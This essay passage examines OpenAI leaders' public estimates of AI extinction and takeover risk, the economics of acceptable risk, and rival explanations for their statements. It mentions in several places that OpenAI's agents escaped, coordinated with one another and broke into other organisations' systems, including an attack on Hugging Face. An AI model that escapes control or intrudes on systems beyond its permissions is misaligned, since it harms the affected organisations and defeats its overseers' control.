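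On 11 September 2026, Shontell interviewed Altman for Fortune and asked him about a 10% chance of extinction. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year* (2026). But he called a 10% risk of killing everybody before the end of the decade "unacceptable", Business Standard reported.

The 10% figure seems to come from Hubinger and the deadline from Coxon. Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to September 2036, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade. Combining them makes the claim considerably more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or 4.4% by the end of 2030. Shendruk (2026) also combines them in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, where he quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then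 gives Hubinger's date as 2030.

A reader skimming the headlines could easily have thought that Altman had accepted the 10%. To see what he did say, it helps to separate three things that a person can offer in reply to such a question:

- An estimate of how likely extinction is. Altman gave none, and said he did not know how to make one.
- A limit on how much risk is tolerable. Altman ruled out 10%, and wanted to ensure that nobody took a risk "anywhere close to that".
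- A promise about conduct. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six", he said, everyone involved has a tremendous responsibility and can't let egos or profit get in the way. He wanted everyone to act so that they ran no risk of that size, "and I believe we can".

Altman ruled out 6% too, so his limit must be lower, but it could be 5% or one in a million. Shontell summarised his position as "no gamble with humanity is OK", which would put the limit at zero, but Altman does not say this in the published quotations. OpenAI could build superintelligence under a limit of zero only if it was certain that nothing would go wrong.

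Altman also can't apply a limit without an estimate. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, OpenAI doesn't know whether the risk is already above 6%. His "I believe we can" shows that he thinks the company and others can keep the risk below that, so he must have at least a rough idea of its size.

Altman's answers in July and September are hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks the odds are very low, and hears a question about 10%, would probably object that 10% is far too high, even without a number of their own. Altman did not do so in any of the published quotations. He may have become more worried, or he may not have wanted to sound complacent that week.

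In both 2023 and 2026 Altman argued that the exact figure makes no difference to how people should behave. It makes no difference to whether they should take the danger seriously, since even 0.5% of eight billion people is 40 million. But it matters much more when deciding whether to build the machine. Almost everyone would stop at a 50% chance of calamity, while many people who share Altman's hopes for AI would carry on at 0.5%. The three figures he listed in September are close together, and he considers all of them too high, so he avoided the range where the number would affect his decision.

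In the published transcript of the interview, Fortune summarised Altman as saying that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case. To argue in such a case that the chance of disaster is acceptably small, OpenAI would need the kind of estimate that Altman said he did not know how to make.

### A director who gives numbers

Sutskever, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki do not appear to have given a probability in public. Sutskever came closest in 2023, when a writer from The Atlantic asked whether he could imagine an AI pursuing some purpose other than helping humanity flourish. "I don't want it to happen," he said, but he accepted that it could. He and Murati had already signed the extinction statement, which gives no probability.

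Paul Christiano has been far more willing to give figures. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He helps to supervise OpenAI's leaders but does not run the company, and his figures are personal estimates.

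Christiano gave early estimates in April 2023, after leaving OpenAI. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) quoted him as putting the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10% to 20%. He also thought the chance of "doom" might be as high as 50-50 shortly after AI systems reached human level. He thought a takeover would most likely come after people had put AI to work everywhere, so that if the systems ever turned on people, the systems would certainly win.

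In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In a passage that Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* quoted, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if they lose control. He was more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths.

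Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Inc. Russia. These figures are more precise than "meaningful", which is as vague as "very low".

In November his figures were much higher. On the 10th he gave the Hinton Lecture, a public talk on AI safety in Toronto. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die" was an AI accident. The probability could still be well under 50%, because the most likely cause of death only has to be likelier than each other cause, such as heart disease or cancer.

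He gave three other figures that month:

1. He put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
2. He put it near 50% over three years if AI laboratories fail to take proactive steps, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported.
3. In the lecture, he put at "maybe 20 percent" the chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered "collateral damage", as Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted him.

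The 10% and 20% estimates are consistent because the 20% also covers disasters less severe than a takeover, such as a failed takeover that would shut down power grids for months.

The one-year and three-year figures together imply that the danger grows quickly. If the chance of getting through the first year is 90% and the chance of getting through all three is 50%, the chance of getting through each of the last two must average about 75% (0.90 × 0.745 × 0.745 ≈ 0.50). The yearly risk would thus rise from 10% to about 25%. The comparison is rough because only the three-year figure depends on what the laboratories do. But someone who fears that AI will soon automate AI research and then improve itself faster and faster would expect the risk to rise steeply.

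Christiano had probably become more worried since September. His one-year figure rose from 4% to 10%, and he told the Toronto audience that the last three to six months had been "extremely alarming". The rise in his three-year figure from 15% to nearly 50% doesn't prove that he was more worried, because the second figure assumes that the laboratories fail to act. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, he saw a 22% chance that they fail and put the risk at only 5% if they do act, since 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% is about 15%. But a 22% chance of failure would be a surprisingly hopeful estimate from someone who says the industry is not on track.

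A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* was disappointed that Christiano was joining. The commenter complained that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". If the appointment did put pressure on Christiano to sound reassuring, he seems to have resisted it so far.

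Christiano's figures also show how easily an estimate's conditions get lost when others report it. In the lecture, he had said that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he gave no deadline. Wilkins opened his article by suggesting that a coin toss might be humanity's best odds "over the next year or so". Christiano's figure for the coming year was 20%, for a much broader event, so anyone who read only the opening would have thought he put the risk more than twice as high as he did.

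### What other people's figures measure

Journalists often list p(doom) figures side by side, even though the people giving them don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The table shows how much each speaker specified.

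| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | "Closer to the 0.5 than the 50" per cent | "Existential calamity" | Not given |
| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | Not given |
| Christiano, 2023 | 10% to 20% | Takeover, with many or most people dead | Not given |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% | Takeover | One year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Near 50% | Takeover, if laboratories fail to act | Three years |
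| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | Not given |
| Musk | 10% to 20% | Not given | Not given |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Not given | Not given |

Several of these people give estimates of around 10%, but for different periods and outcomes. Christiano's 10% is for one year, while Hubinger's is for ten. At a constant rate, 10% a year would come to about 65% over ten years (1 − 0.9^10). But Hubinger's estimate is for the death of everyone, whereas many people might survive the takeover that Christiano fears. Amodei's range covers any catastrophe, so his estimate for extinction alone could be much lower than 10%.

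Of these answers, Altman's from 2023 seems to show the least alarm. It is also the oldest except for Christiano's first figures, and Altman gave it before any of OpenAI's agents had escaped.

People outside these companies disagree even more. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

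### The case for declining

Shendruk argues that p(doom) figures are not backed by data. She writes that when an expert says 10%, it "sounds scientific", as if he knew something other people don't, and gives an otherwise wild claim an air of authority.

She is right that these figures don't come from counting. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from records of millions of houses, some of which have burned. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no such record, or base rate, to start from. Someone could use a similar class of events instead, but the estimate would depend almost entirely on which class they chose. It would be low if they chose past technologies, because none has killed everyone, and high if they chose arrivals of a more intelligent species, because many animals have died out after them.

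A precise figure can also suggest more knowledge than the speaker has. Someone who says 10% appears to have ruled out 3% and 30%, although very few people could defend that. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. He also cites a 2022 survey in which answers for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.1% to 100%. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with little reason to trust any one expert's number.

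Experience will do little to show which estimate is more accurate. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower one. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.5%, and a listener thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, the listener should favour the second forecaster by only 52.5% to 47.5%, because the second gave survival a 99.5% chance and the first gave it 90% (0.995 / (0.995 + 0.90) ≈ 0.525).

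*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an essay on a website that argues against building superintelligence, warns that stating a high p(doom) could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A researcher might say 80% because she expects nobody to act, but her listeners might think she means that nothing can be done. If they then give up, they could allow a disaster they could have prevented.

### The case for at least a range

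All these objections are stronger against a single precise number than against a range. The reason Altman gave TMZ for not giving an exact number does not explain why he would not give a range. "Very low" is already a kind of range, but he does not state its limits. If he means less than 1%, he could say so without claiming any special ability to predict the future.

OpenAI has to decide every few months whether to train a more capable model, even though the lack of a base rate makes the risk hard to estimate. By going ahead, it acts as though the risk is small enough. Suppose a six-month delay would halve the chance that AI kills everyone. If the chance is 10%, the delay saves 400 million lives in expectation. If it is 0.001%, the delay saves 40,000, and an AI that speeds up medical research might save more than that by arriving six months earlier. People who disagree about whether to delay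 may only disagree about whether the chance is closer to 10% or 0.001%, and they can't find out unless both sides give their estimates.

The numbers need not be exact for this purpose. One commenter on Hanania's post thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) figures like baseball cards, and argues that even 5% would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. Someone who accepts this doesn't need to know whether the figure is 10% or 20%, but would still need to know whether it is nearer 5% or 0.001%. The argument is therefore a reason to ask for rough figures and not to be reassured by ones that sound small.

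Forecasters can also make their forecasts easier to check by predicting events that would come before a catastrophe. Christiano's fears are based partly on his prediction that AI will automate AI research within a few months to several years. People should trust his other numbers more if this happens in 2027, and will have good reason to trust them less if it hasn't happened by 2032.

On balance, Altman is justified in refusing to name an exact figure, but he should name a range. A private citizen could reasonably decline to answer, but Altman runs a company that is building the technology and has already ruled out a 6% risk as too dangerous. His employees, regulators and everyone else whose lives are at stake can't tell whether he is keeping to that limit unless they know what he thinks the risk is.

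His refusal is still weak evidence about what he privately believes. If he said 5%, critics would repeat it at hearings and ask why OpenAI was still operating, and if he said 0.01%, they would ask how he could know. A chief executive would have good reason to be vague whether he privately held either estimate or had never tried to make one.

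## Whether the claims are consistent, and how the pairing is explained

OpenAI's leaders say that superintelligence may be only years away, that it could end humanity, and that they are confident enough to keep building towards it. A person can consistently believe all three, provided they think the conditional risk (the chance of extinction if people build superintelligence) is small, or that researchers will make it small in time.

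The engineer can defend her confidence by pointing to test flights. OpenAI has much less to point to.

### Confidence without a solution

Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that "we have not solved alignment", according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He believed that no other laboratory had solved it either, and said he got nervous when he heard rumours of people who thought they could keep training because "their model is a nice guy". But he believed that people could keep control even as AI approached superintelligence.

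These statements are compatible because the first is about 2026 and the second is about the future. Altman's confidence therefore depends on a forecast that researchers will make enough progress before superintelligence arrives.

He explained that forecast in December 2024 at the New York Times DealBook Summit, when an interviewer asked whether he had faith that someone would find a way around the existential threat. Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic* reported his answer: "I have faith that researchers will figure out to avoid that." He admitted that he was "a little bit too optimistic by nature", and he thought deep learning could help with such hard problems. He was candid, but his assumption that clever people would find a solution is not evidence about alignment. Clever people have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and have not yet made it practical. They may well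 succeed, but it would have been a mistake to bet everyone's life on their doing so by a particular year.

OpenAI does have some evidence. Its models mostly do what people ask, its researchers can often read a model's reasoning, and it stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Altman said that attack had surprised him. The agents had discovered one another and coordinated, and he called OpenAI's response its "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. If OpenAI can't predict what its current models will do, it has less reason to trust its predictions about far more capable ones. Altman also said Astra is not an existential threat, which may be true but is little evidence about Astra's successors.

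In November 2026, Pachocki wrote that safety research would probably not keep up if developers let pretraining accelerate as much as it could. This made confidence harder to justify, because anyone who agrees with him and thinks superintelligence is near can be confident only if they expect developers to slow down. OpenAI's position has since depended at least as much on a prediction about politics as on one about machine learning.

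The evidence for that political prediction is mixed. When Fortune asked Altman about bringing together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google to discuss common safety measures, he said, "I think that will happen". But Mint reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had pushed back against calls for a slowdown, and that President Trump opposed mandatory guardrails.

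Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and never would. He could support the claim about the past by showing that its models so far have lacked the abilities needed to kill everyone. The promise about the future is harder to defend, because he does not know how to estimate the risk.

### Should a careful developer join the race?

Someone can also think the conditional risk is large and still build superintelligence without contradicting themselves, if they believe the risk would be even larger without their involvement. Altman made this argument from inevitability to Musk in 2015. Whether it works depends on numbers that nobody knows, but an example with invented values can show which numbers matter most.

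Suppose that if OpenAI stays out, another company builds the first superintelligence and the risk of extinction is 12%. If OpenAI enters, it has an even chance of being first. Because OpenAI is more careful, its system carries a risk of 8%, while a rival's still carries 12%. The total risk of extinction is then 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 12% = 10%, so OpenAI lowers the risk by entering.

Now suppose that adding a competitor also makes every company hurry, which raises the risk by five percentage points whoever wins. The total risk rises to 15%, so OpenAI makes the world more dangerous by entering, even though it is the most careful company in the race.

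On these figures, OpenAI should enter only if the race effect is smaller than two points, which is its chance of winning (one half) times its safety advantage (four points). Even if OpenAI were certain to win, a race effect of more than four points would outweigh its safety advantage. With an even chance of winning and a race effect of five points, OpenAI would break even only if its rivals' systems carried a risk of 18%, ten points more than its own.

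A defender of OpenAI could reply that a leading company can persuade the others to slow down. Suppose an agreement to do so would cut the risk by ten points, and OpenAI's presence raises the chance of an agreement from 20% to 50%. That lowers the total risk by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, from 15% to 12%, the same as if OpenAI had stayed out.

A critic could reply that OpenAI also produced new competitors. Amodei and Sutskever both left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, so the race effect should include some of the pressure those companies add. The critic could also deny that somebody is bound to build superintelligence. If there were a one-in-four chance that nobody would build it without OpenAI, the risk of staying out would be 0.75 × 12% = 9%, and entering would be a mistake even with no race effect.

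Nobody has measured OpenAI's effect on the race, so the argument from inevitability can't show that founding the company was right. The argument also doesn't settle what OpenAI should do now. If it closed tomorrow, its researchers and investors would probably move to rivals, and the race would continue. Someone could consistently think that the founders made a terrible mistake in 2015 and that OpenAI can now do the most good by staying in the race and pressing for limits.

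### How much risk is superintelligence worth?

In September 2026 Altman argued that people should not want to stop developing AI. He acknowledged to Fortune that "you can always say, 'Let's be Luddites'". But he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when people also found the machines frightening, and said he "wouldn't go back".

Few people would, but the Industrial Revolution did not carry a serious risk of killing everyone, and people can approve of a gamble in hindsight only if they survive it. To decide whether superintelligence is worth the risk, people need some way to weigh its benefits against the chance of extinction.

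Stanford economist Charles Jones was interested in how developers like Altman present AI as potentially more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

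In Jones's first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but also carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and people have to decide when to switch it off. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. This ratio rises as they get richer. They should switch AI off when the ratio reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing a year of life then cancels out a 10% gain in consumption.

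How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer. They would accept a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%.
- If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer. The total risk is then about 4%.

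If the yearly risk is 2%, people should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so in both cases they should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, so the results are useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is.

His second model is closer to the choice OpenAI's leaders describe. People take the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that people should accept in each case.

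| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling adds about the same) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (each doubling adds half as much as the last) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

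Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower two rows. In the middle row, people today already have six units of well-being a year out of a possible seven, so even infinite consumption can add only one. Ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that unit, so the acceptable risk is about 7% rather than one in seven. Longer lives make far more difference because a lower death rate, like a lower risk of extinction, reduces the chance of dying, and the value of that reduction does not shrink as people get richer.

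*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about consumption from a model in which the danger builds up as the economy grows. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, people should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI accelerates growth.

Altman believes that AI could eventually contribute to cures for all diseases. If he is right, and the middle row describes people's preferences, Jones's model would justify a risk of up to 29%. Altman told Fortune that even 6% was too much. His stated limit is therefore much stricter than one calculated from his own hopes would be.

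This doesn't make his limit irrational, because Jones's second model offers only two options, adopting the AI at a fixed risk or never adopting it. As Jones points out, people could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing is best in some cases.

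Even people who expect great medical advances from superintelligence may have good reason to want it later. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a year's delay would lead to about 40 million more deaths, or 0.5% of the population. Leaving aside wealth and future generations, the delay is worthwhile if a year of safety research reduces the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If the risk is 10%, the research would need to remove only a twentieth of it.

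Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people disagree. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, which seems a reason to accept less risk. When Jones gives future people almost as much weight as present ones, with infinite consumption and the middle row's preferences, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if lives stay the same length. But it rises to 91% if lives get longer, because every later generation benefits too. Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction on those terms, so using the model to set an actual limit would be unwise.

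It also does not settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Jones notes that poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Any single limit on risk would therefore be too strict for some people and too loose for others. Most people also have no say in what OpenAI builds.

### Do people who expect AI soon also expect disaster?

If people who expect superintelligence soon usually gave high estimates of extinction risk, Altman's "very low" would be surprising, since he expects it soon too. To find out whether they do, researchers have to ask the same people about both timing and risk.

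The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that did this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The participants spent eight weeks reading and arguing with one another. The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31.

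Both groups expected AI to surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. But the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. Dividing each group's chance of catastrophe by its chance of such AI gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, about 170 times higher. Their disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen after such AI arrived.

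The two groups gave very different dates for a later stage, when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So higher estimates of risk went with nearer dates for something more like superintelligence, but not with nearer dates for AGI. The sceptics seem to have expected a long interval in which AI outperforms people at most work without taking over. The groups' estimates of risk over the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI and the worried group 40%.

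The institute chose these participants because they disagreed about the risk, so their answers can't show how common either combination is. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would take more notice of real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face three years later was closer to that kind of evidence than anything they had seen when they took part.

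The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Over half also thought that the risk of losing control of AI, possibly with catastrophic results, was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. These two majorities may overlap only partly. For example, if 70% expected AGI soon and 55% thought the risk had reached that level, as few as 25% might have believed both.

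Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a different set of 111 people, all with training or experience in machine learning. They were about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed. He found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and those who saw it as an agent that might resist. The first group tended to think the dangers were overstated and to want AGI sooner.

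Field asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it, so his survey gives only indirect evidence on the question. The most relevant item was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. This fits the idea that people who expect AGI sooner worry more. But the statement covers both how far away AGI is and whether to worry about it, so someone might disagree because they think even distant dangers deserve attention.

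OpenAI's leaders don't fit neatly into either of Field's clusters. They warn that AI might escape human control, like the people who see it as an agent, but they are in a hurry to build it.

Altman thinks superintelligence is near and calls the odds of extinction very low, which is enough to disprove the claim that anyone who expects superintelligence soon must think extinction likely. Christiano also thinks it is near, but gives alarming figures. A handful of people with a stake in the company can't show what most people believe, partly because of who chooses to work there. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years and thinks it will probably kill everyone is unlikely to apply for a job building it, and may resign if they reach that view later. OpenAI's leadership would then consist mostly of people who expect superintelligence soon and think extinction unlikely, even if that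 combination were rare elsewhere.

### Explanation 1: they believe it, and feel they have to compete

OpenAI's leaders could make consistent claims without believing them. If they do believe them, and compete because they think others would build superintelligence anyway, they should have started warning about the danger before they had a financial interest in AI. They should also say the same things in private as in public, and accept some costly delays, especially when rivals delay too.

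Much of the record is consistent. Altman described the extinction risk on his blog nine months before OpenAI was founded, and in a private email to Musk he gave the same reason for building AI that he later gave in public. In 2026 OpenAI paused important work after its agents escaped.

Even a hostile critic thinks Altman means what he says about the future. Truthdig describes him as on a "messianic mission" and reports that in 2018 he signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies. He also told The New Yorker that winning, to him, means "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us". Signing up with Nectome is decent evidence that he believes in extraordinary technology, but not that he fears extinction.

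OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team fits this explanation less well, since the company apparently gave the team far less computing power than most readers of its pledge would have expected. A defender of the explanation could blame competition, because chips used for safety research can't train the next product. But if competition can excuse every failure to be careful, no evidence could count against the explanation.

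A better test is whether OpenAI takes precautions that would put it at little disadvantage, such as offering to accept a specific limit if its main competitors do the same. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down, and was prevented only by competition, would have strong reason to make that offer. OpenAI had not made one by early December 2026, and this is the strongest evidence against the explanation.

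### Explanation 2: it is promotion

The critic Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, thinks Altman uses talk of superintelligence to change the subject. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus wrote that when Altman is in trouble, "he often tries to change the narrative with hype". In April 2026, Altman faced an unflattering investigation in The New Yorker and questions about OpenAI's finances. OpenAI then published a report on superintelligence, and Marcus doubted that it was about anything real or imminent.

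If promotion is the main explanation, OpenAI's predictions should become bolder when it needs money or good publicity, and its leaders should avoid saying things that would worry investors. The need for money plausibly explains the cheerful tone of Altman's essays in 2024 and 2025. But those essays predict superintelligence soon without mentioning extinction, so promotion explains the predictions better than it explains the warnings. The omission is also some evidence against some people's argument that a company calls its product dangerous to make it sound powerful, since Altman would have had good reason to mention the danger in the essays if he had been relying on that effect.

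He was in much worse trouble in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Mint, he said of the incidents, "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen." He also said he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI was making a decision "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. The second remark is easy to make before he has to act on it, but neither is what one would expect if Marcus were right. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", from the same month, fits Marcus's theory much better.

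OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 looks like a bigger sacrifice. Altman told Fortune that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so. Anthropic, which faced many of the same concerns, went ahead with its listing. But the New York Times had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was considering waiting until the following year, according to Prothom Alo. Shares in Musk's SpaceX were falling at the time, after that company's listing. OpenAI may therefore have had a financial reason to wait, so the delay is only weak evidence that it puts safety ahead of money.

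### Explanation 3: they want to shape regulation

Critics have long suspected that OpenAI warns of catastrophe to get rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. A company with that aim would likely make its most frightening warnings to legislators and ask for laws, because a voluntary agreement can't keep a competitor out of the market.

The evidence is poor on both points. In 2023 Altman warned senators of "significant harm to the world", much milder than what he had told investors that January. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but its proposal two months later for limiting superintelligence did not mention legislation.

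A version of this explanation that fits better is that a company makes voluntary promises to persuade legislators that stricter laws are unnecessary. If so, its promises should come when new laws look likely. In September 2026 politicians from both American parties called for action after AI agents had escaped and safety researchers had resigned, according to Prothom Alo, and Altman was soon hinting at a pact between the leading companies. But those events would also have alarmed a sincere person, so the timing is consistent with either motive. The content of the pact is better evidence, because a company trying to avoid regulation should prefer promises that outsiders can't check, and OpenAI has mostly offered promises of that kind.

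### Explanation 4: they tell different audiences different things

The New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, concerns whether people can trust what Altman tells them. It describes how Sutskever sent secret memos to three other directors in the autumn of 2023. They had been discussing for weeks whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company.

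Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos that Amodei had compiled, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reported that some of the former insiders Farrow and Marantz spoke to thought Altman too untrustworthy to oversee the technology that OpenAI was founded to build. In the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators, world leaders, investors and the public.

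Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for Sutskever's memos, because he wrote them while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman has denied in court that he was trying to deceive the board.

The allegations are about whether he was honest with colleagues. They don't show that he secretly believes superintelligence is safe, or that he secretly believes it will kill everyone. If the allegations are true, people should give less weight to everything he says about superintelligence, including his reassurances, and more to private documents and actions that required a sacrifice.

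If Altman adjusts his message to his audience, his statements from the same period should differ in ways that suit each audience. They do differ, but in 2023 he gave investors a starker warning than he gave regulators, the opposite of what he would do if he wanted to frighten regulators and soothe investors. In this case, his wording was more cautious in more formal settings.

An honest person might also behave this way, since most people speak more freely at a conference than under oath. Choosing what to emphasise is deceptive only when it leaves listeners with a false belief. Readers of Altman's essays from 2024 and 2025 could easily have concluded that he no longer thought extinction was possible. If he still thought it was, the essays were misleading, even if every sentence in them was true.

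### Which explanation is best?

The four explanations can all be partly true, and they explain different things. Sincere belief best explains where the pairing came from, because Altman was already worried about extinction before he had an AI company to promote or protect. It also explains the 2026 pauses better than the others do. Differences between audiences best explain why he mentions extinction in some statements and not in others from the same year. The need for money probably made the essays more cheerful, and a wish to avoid strict laws may help explain why OpenAI's proposals are so vague.

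The period from late 2024 to the end of 2025 is the least certain, because Altman's public statements don't show why he stopped mentioning extinction in his essays. Private messages from those months could settle the question, as his emails to Musk did for 2015.
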